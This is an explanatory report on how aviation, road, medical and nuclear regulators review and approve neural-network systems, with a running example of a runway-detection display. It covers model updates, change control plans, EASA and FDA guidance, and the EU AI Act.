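The applicant can use this to save work. Suppose 200 aircraft record 20,000 landings in a year, the old version fails on 20 of them, and the two versions disagree on 20. Experts need to examine only those 20 disagreements to compare the versions. If the old version was wrong in 15 of them and the new one in 5, the new version has 20 − 15 + 5 = 10 failures, half as many as the old version. If instead the old version was wrong in 5 and the new one in 15, the new version has 30 failures and exceeds its budget.

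The numbers are small, so the estimate is rough. The experts should also look at where the disagreements occurred, because a version that does better on resurfaced runways and worse at small airfields may have a lower overall failure rate but be more dangerous for some owners. Recordings show only what the camera saw while pilots followed the old version's guidance, so the applicant has to repeat the tests in which the guidance affects the flight.

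Much of the old safety case may remain valid. If the use has not changed, the hazard analysis, the operating conditions and the labels on the old images probably still apply. But the applicant has to run the proofs again and start a new count of test landings. The applicant also has to reassess the independent check, because engineers tested it on errors that resembled the old network's, and the new network may make different ones. The same applies if the applicant changes the lens or the compiler instead of the weights.

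Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. An applicant that relies on such a model cannot promise that the approved version is the one in use. For a safety-critical system, the applicant should keep its own fixed copy of the model, or at least have a contract that forbids unannounced changes and a way to detect them.

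Software can help to enforce such rules. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools for managing machine learning in service. Some tools automatically block an update that fails to meet a safety limit or has no record of where it came from. But few of the studies tested their methods under realistic conditions. An automatic block also depends on a well-chosen limit, and would have let SMIRK through at 3 per cent.

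### Agreeing on changes in advance

A full review of every update could discourage useful improvements. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers of medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022. The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

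The guidance recommends three parts:

- A description of the changes, specific enough for the FDA to judge them.
- A protocol that explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the results that it must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The plan covers only the changes it describes, and those changes generally have to leave the device's intended use the same. In one example from the FDA, software monitors intensive-care patients for signs that they are becoming unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms without missing more real cases. If the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before offering that function.

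With such a plan, the FDA approves a method of making updates before anyone knows what the updates will be. The tests in the protocol have to catch a bad update, because no outside reviewer might look at it before release. This approach is reasonable for small, predictable changes whose effects the manufacturer can measure quickly. It is riskier if the dangerous failures are rare, since a short test will usually miss them.

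A similar plan for the runway network might allow the applicant to add images of more paved runways, but not night landings or a new camera. The limit should stay fixed at 1 failure in 1,000 landings. If the plan instead allowed each version to fail up to 10 per cent more often than the one before, ten updates could raise the failure rate to 2.6 times its original value, even though each update passed. Each version would also need new test landings, and the applicant should keep the previous version ready to reinstall in case owners report problems that the tests missed.

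## How aviation, road transport, medicine and nuclear power do it

Real authorities differ over who reviews a network, when the review starts, what evidence it requires, and whether the network needs approval before use. The review of the runway network most closely resembles aviation practice. An American carmaker, by contrast, can sell a car that relies on neural networks without first getting federal approval.

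### Aviation

Aviation authorities start examining a system early, before it flies. The National Academies observe that the FAA generally gets involved while a safety system is still in development, whereas the American road-safety regulator usually gets involved near the end. EASA advises authorities to begin with informal technical discussions about the system's purpose, its limits, the human's role and the source of the data before discussing how to approve it.

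EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), known as SC-AI-01, is a *special condition*, an extra requirement for a design feature that existing rules do not cover. EASA wrote it after applicants proposed systems containing neural networks. The rules for light aircraft already covered equipment safety, but EASA judged that they did not adequately cover explainability or ethics.

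SC-AI-01, a three-page special condition, mainly requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in one chapter of EASA's first concept paper on machine learning, and to plan the development accordingly. That paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, is 174 pages long and contains the detailed requirements. A concept paper is normally only guidance, but the special condition makes these objectives binding on the applicant.

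The objectives that apply depend on the kind of system and how serious its failure would be. They address the problems that reviewers of the runway network would face: whether the data are correct, complete and representative, whether the network is robust, how far people can understand it, and how to handle the remaining risk. They also call for guarantees that the network has no unintended functions, which is probably the hardest demand to meet because reviewers cannot trace a network's weights to its requirements. EASA attached no standard method of compliance to SC-AI-01, so an applicant has to propose one and persuade the reviewers that it is good enough.

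#### From special conditions to general rules

EASA has started to replace this case-by-case approach with general rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. Until both become law, an applicant can use NPA 2025-07 as a guide to what EASA is likely to want, but not as a route to approval.

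EASA sorts AI by how much it does without a person:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information without influencing decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand a situation or decide what to do |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically, under a person's oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

The runway display would be at Level 1. NPA 2025-07 covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with them. EASA told the training magazine Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be. The proposal also forbids safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers can still retrain a network on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change.

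The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that AI should support pilots but never have authority of its own, and it considers a system unsuitable if people cannot understand or trace its inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this standard would exclude almost every network that interprets images. EASA instead asks for a level of explanation that suits the situation. For example, a pilot needs to know when not to trust the runway display, and can learn that without understanding the network's weights.

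In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035. He gave the same date for Level 3 systems that a person can override, and 2050 for those that nobody can.

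#### The draft industry standard

Companies also need an agreed way to meet the rules. The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been working on one since 2019, called both ARP6983 and ED-324. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.

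The draft also applies only to functions up to level C on aviation's scale, where A is the most critical. Level C is for failures with major effects. Balduzzi and colleagues rated wrong guidance without a warning as major when a pilot is flying. On that analysis, an applicant could use the standard for the runway display. The standard would not cover the same network in an automatic landing system unless other safeguards justified a lower level for the network.

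The first issue leaves out human factors and information security. An applicant could follow it completely without finding out whether pilots trust the display too much or whether somebody has tampered with the images. Separate reports on both subjects are in preparation.

SAE International and EUROCAE received about 1,800 comments on the draft standard in a ballot that ended in April 2025, and at the time aimed to publish it in June 2026. As of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

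#### PilotEye

The best-known test of whether a neural network can pass an aviation review is PilotEye, a system for light aircraft that uses cameras to detect and track aeroplanes, helicopters and drones. The American avionics maker Avidyne announced in July 2021 that it was developing and certifying PilotEye with Daedalean (Avidyne, 2021). Hughes (2023), in *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first*, reported that Avidyne hoped to receive FAA certification in 2023, with EASA validating it at the same time.

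Neither authority appears to have announced a certificate by December 2026. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) quoted EASA's AI programme manager as saying that its framework made a first Level 1 certification possible in 2025. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) still includes PilotEye among the AI products that companies are bringing to light aircraft, but this does not show that PilotEye has been certified.

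Certification has taken much longer than the company expected, but the reason is unclear. The applicant may have struggled to produce the evidence, the authorities may have struggled to decide what evidence they wanted, or the companies may have had other priorities. Authorities rarely publish unfinished applications, so outsiders can't learn much from them. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual traffic detection and visual landing among the specific uses for which EASA is preparing guidance, so the runway network would face much the same questions as PilotEye.

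### Road vehicles

Under a 1966 law, carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before sale, but it can test them afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. Most of its standards concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. A car can meet them all even if its neural network detects pedestrians poorly.

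Individual states can require permits for driverless cars. California had granted them to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the permits that month, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars.

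Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions. A reviewer who asked when it would be dangerous might have thought of a person under the car. American regulators learned of the problem from the accident, and Cruise could then correct every car in the fleet.

#### Type approval

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, a system called *type approval*. The authority, or a testing organisation working for it, examines the manufacturer's documents and tests sample vehicles. In the European Union, an approval from one member state is normally valid in all of them.

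Many technical rules for road vehicles come from a United Nations forum. UN Regulation 157, for example, covers cars that keep their lane and their distance on motorways without the driver watching the road. In December 2021, Germany's road authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation for speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour. The regulation requires track and road tests and an examination of the manufacturer's safety analysis. It mostly specifies how the car must behave and lets the manufacturer decide whether to use a neural network.

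The UN forum has also been working on rules for automated driving in general. A draft from early 2026 would require the manufacturer to present a safety case, pass an audit of how it manages safety, put its cars through track and road tests, and report on their performance after sale. This approach is much closer to the review of the runway network than a list of braking distances would be, and it depends much more on reviewers who can find the weak points in a safety case.

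#### Tesla in the United States and the Netherlands

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes, including in towns, while the driver watches the road. American customers have used versions of it since 2020 without any federal approval. NHTSA has acted after release, as in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars because its simpler Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive.

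To sell the same system in Europe, Tesla applied to the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. UN rules for driver assistance did not allow everything the system does, so Tesla also needed an exemption that European law offers for new technology. The manufacturer has to show that the technology is at least as safe as technology that meets the existing rules. A national authority can then grant provisional approval for its own country. Other member states may accept it, and the European Commission decides whether to extend it to the whole Union.

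In November 2025, Tesla announced that the RDW had committed to approving the system in February 2026, and encouraged people to thank the authority. The RDW replied that it expected Tesla to show in February that the system met the requirements, and that messages from the public would not affect its decision. The RDW reportedly approved the system in April 2026, at first only for the Netherlands.

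The RDW was right to insist that a date for evidence is different from a date for approval. An authority that promises a decision by a set date may find it hard to refuse when the evidence is weak. But the exemption also gives one office a great deal of responsibility. If other countries rely on the Dutch review without examining the evidence, a mistake by a few reviewers could affect roads across Europe.

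#### Standards for the evidence

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, describes how to manage the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, choosing and checking data, testing, and monitoring after sale, and it calls for an argument that connects this evidence to the safety of the vehicle. It is a *publicly available specification*, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard because it needs less agreement. It supplements older standards for electronic faults and for systems that cause harm while working as designed.

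UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a complete autonomous product. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the manufacturer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of test miles. The list can remind a team of something it forgot, such as children in unusual clothes, but a team can also address every item badly, so the standard also calls for an independent assessment.

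Federal law does not require American manufacturers to follow either standard. This could change, since the National Academies note that international standards often form the basis of national rules. For now, a company that follows UL 4600 may have no regulator to submit its evidence to, even though it produces much of what an aviation authority would want.

### Medicine

In the United States, the FDA generally has to authorise diagnostic software before a company can sell it. Companies can ask the FDA for advice before they start a study, but many approach it only when they have results. In Europe, the reviewers usually work for *notified bodies*, independent organisations that governments designate to assess medical devices.

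#### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. The system decides by itself whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist, so the clinic doesn't need anyone who can interpret the photographs. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues describe the trial that led the FDA to authorise IDx-DR in April 2018.

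The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The developers froze the software beforehand. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after about four hours of training. Experts at an independent reading centre in Wisconsin then graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers used these grades as the right answers.

The researchers set thresholds in advance for *sensitivity* (the share of people with the disease whom the system identifies) and *specificity* (the share of people without it whom the system clears). The main analysis included 819 people.

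| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85 per cent | 87.2 per cent | 81.8 to 91.2 |
| Specificity | 82.5 per cent | 90.7 per cent | 88.3 to 92.7 |

The measured sensitivity passed the 85 per cent threshold, but the interval extends below it, so the true value could be slightly lower. The estimate is less precise than the one for specificity because only 198 of the 819 people had the disease. Among people with readable reference images, the system gave a result for 96 per cent. A clinic needs a plan for the rest, who could otherwise go home without a diagnosis.

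The effect on patients depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The system would find about 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 of the 900 healthy people, so roughly half of all referrals would be unnecessary. This may be worthwhile for patients who would otherwise have no eye examination, because a specialist can correct an unnecessary referral. Missing 13 patients is more dangerous, particularly if they skip their next test because of a negative result.

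The trial was much like the review of the runway network. The independent grading was especially important because Abràmoff had founded the company that made IDx-DR and paid for the trial. The FDA also authorised IDx-DR only for use with a particular camera, in adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

#### The usual evidence

Most later devices reached the market with less evidence. By mid-2025, the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries, mostly for radiology. The great majority went through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is *substantially equivalent* to one already on the market. IDx-DR could not use this process because no similar device existed. Once the FDA had authorised IDx-DR, the maker of a competing device, EyeArt, could use it for comparison, but also ran a trial with new patients.

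In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of the devices, the summaries described only *retrospective* studies, which use existing records or images. For 93, the summaries reported no evaluation at more than one site. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for published clinical validation of 521 devices and found none for 226 of them, or 43 per cent.

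Manufacturers may have given the FDA unpublished evidence, so these counts don't show that the FDA authorised 226 devices without any. But hospitals can't judge that evidence. A retrospective study can show that a network finds tumours in stored scans, but not whether busy radiologists notice its warnings or whether it still works with a different scanner. Epic's sepsis program shows how much a program's performance can change at a new hospital. Epic sold it without FDA clearance, so medical software isn't always approved before use either.

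Retrospective evidence is sometimes enough. If a network only moves urgent scans to the front of a queue and a radiologist still reads every scan, a mistake may delay a patient's diagnosis but probably won't prevent it. IDx-DR needed stronger evidence because no doctor would look at the photographs. The FDA's practice is reasonable where it follows this distinction, but comparing new devices with older ones can weaken it over time. The FDA may accept a device as equivalent to a second, which it accepted as equivalent to a third that was tested years ago on different patients. The FDA does let manufacturers agree with it in advance on some later changes.

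### Nuclear power

National regulators oversee nuclear plants throughout their lives, and a plant's operator remains responsible for the safety of its equipment, whoever made it. Whether the operator needs permission for a change depends on how the change affects safety. In the United States, operators can make many minor changes without approval if they record an evaluation, but they need a licence amendment for changes with larger effects on safety. An operator could therefore install a network that searches old maintenance reports without special approval, but would need approval for one that controls when the reactor shuts down.

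In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It offers principles and creates no new requirements. According to the paper, the care an AI system needs depends on how serious the consequences of a failure would be and how much the system does without a person. A program that suggests which pipe to inspect first ranks low on both if engineers make the final choice and will inspect all the pipes anyway.

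The three regulators think existing principles of nuclear safety still apply. One is *defence in depth*, which means using several layers of protection so that no single failure causes an accident. For example, a designer could let a network recommend how to run a pump more efficiently while an independent conventional system enforces the limits on pressure and temperature. The paper also covers human factors, managing AI over its life, and the documents a regulator would need.

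The principles do not solve the problem of estimating how likely a neural network is to fail in rare conditions. Engineers analyse reactor safety partly by adding up the probabilities of failures, and they have no accepted way to calculate this one. An operator can test a network on thousands of simulated accidents, but there are hardly any real accidents to check the simulations against. This is a strong reason not to use networks for functions where the safety analysis requires a very low probability of failure.

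The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, followed the joint paper with an October 2024 study of where its existing guidance might not fit AI. The 2026 common position of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software is more specific than the joint paper and includes rules on reviewers' access. British regulators have since used a regulatory sandbox to discuss possible uses with developers before anyone applies for approval.

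No regulator is publicly known to have approved a neural network for a function that protects a reactor. Plants use AI for less critical work. In November 2024, the operator of California's Diablo Canyon plant announced that it would use generative AI to search and summarise documents. Even this use needs some care, because an engineer who relies on a summary may miss a warning in the original. But the engineer has time to check the document, while nobody would have time to check a neural network's output in the seconds after a reactor's cooling failed.

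### How the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to all sectors. It sets requirements for *high-risk* AI systems, including risk management, good data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its use is on a separate list that includes critical infrastructure.

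The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards, which covers quality management. A manufacturer can use it to organise its work, but it does not specify how accurate a particular network must be.

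The Act reaches the four sectors in different ways:

| Product | How the requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device that a notified body must assess | Directly, together with the law on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in the supply of electricity, probably including nuclear plants | Directly, as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Aircraft equipment | Through future aviation rules | No single date |
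| Road vehicle | Through future vehicle rules | No single date |

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the European Commission has to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules for aircraft and vehicles. An aircraft maker should therefore follow EASA's proposals and not wait for August 2028, the date given in some simpler summaries. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists aviation equipment among the products with that date, and ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* does the same for vehicle safety components.

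This duty has applied to aviation since 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the new law's assurance that aviation keeps its own authorities and approval procedures. The Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" for aviation, whereas it must ensure that new rules for factory machinery "reflect" them by August 2028. The looser wording for aviation leaves EASA more freedom to adapt the requirements.

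The European Union's Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, excluding systems that the provider intends only for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or better performance. According to A&O Shearman, however, a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health or safety. Even if an applicant described the runway display as user assistance, it would probably count, because wrong guidance could lead a pilot to fly into the ground. Reviewers should judge such claims by the hazard analysis, not the product's name.

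Another change could help reviewers of medical devices. A&O Shearman reports that when one company builds a high-risk system on another company's system, the original provider must cooperate, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing. This would help when an applicant has bought a network but never seen the data used to build it. Aircraft makers would benefit only if future aviation rules include something similar.

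Medical manufacturers don't yet know exactly what they will have to do. By August 2027, the Commission must identify requirements in the AI Act that it can limit because product law already gives equal or better protection. Many notified bodies have until 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements take effect, to apply for permission to assess AI under the Act. If too few qualify in time, manufacturers may have to wait for reviewers, much as submissions to the FDA compete for the attention of a smaller staff.

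### Comparing the sectors

| Sector | Who reviews, and when | Main evidence | Approval before use? | What authorities have approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | FAA or EASA, from early in development | Learning assurance, tests and a safety assessment | Yes | No announced certificate for PilotEye |
| Cars in the United States | The manufacturer before sale, NHTSA mostly afterwards | The manufacturer's own certification | No federal approval, but some states require permits for driverless cars | Permits for driverless taxis in some states |
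| Cars in Europe | A national authority, before sale | Documents, track tests and road tests | Yes | Drive Pilot and, reportedly, Tesla's supervised system |
| Medical devices in the United States | FDA, usually once results exist | Often stored images, sometimes a trial with new patients | Usually | More than 1,200 AI-enabled devices |
| Nuclear power | The operator and the national regulator, throughout the plant's life | A safety analysis, with more evidence for more critical functions | Yes, if the effect on safety is large enough | No publicly known network that protects a reactor |

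Some of these differences reflect how much harm a failure could do. A reactor accident could harm a whole region, so it makes sense for nuclear regulators to be the most cautious. But danger can't explain why Tesla needed permission in the Netherlands and not in the United States, since a failure would be equally dangerous in both places. That difference comes from laws much older than the software. Regulators have mostly fitted neural networks into their existing approval systems, so a country that already let carmakers certify their own brakes lets them do the same for neural networks.

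Each field's approach also depends on the evidence available. Hospitals have large collections of images with known diagnoses, so a company can test a diagnostic network cheaply before selling it. Cars cover so many miles that failures soon appear in service, which makes it easier to rely on fixing them afterwards, although other road users bear the risk in the meantime. Nuclear engineers have neither advantage, because the accidents a protective network would have to recognise almost never happen.

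Authorities also have more reason to accept a network if it replaces something that works badly. Many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations, and human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States. Reactors already have conventional protection that engineers can analyse, so a neural network would have to offer a large benefit to justify the uncertainty it adds. The case for the runway display is similarly weaker in good weather, when a pilot can land by looking out of the window.
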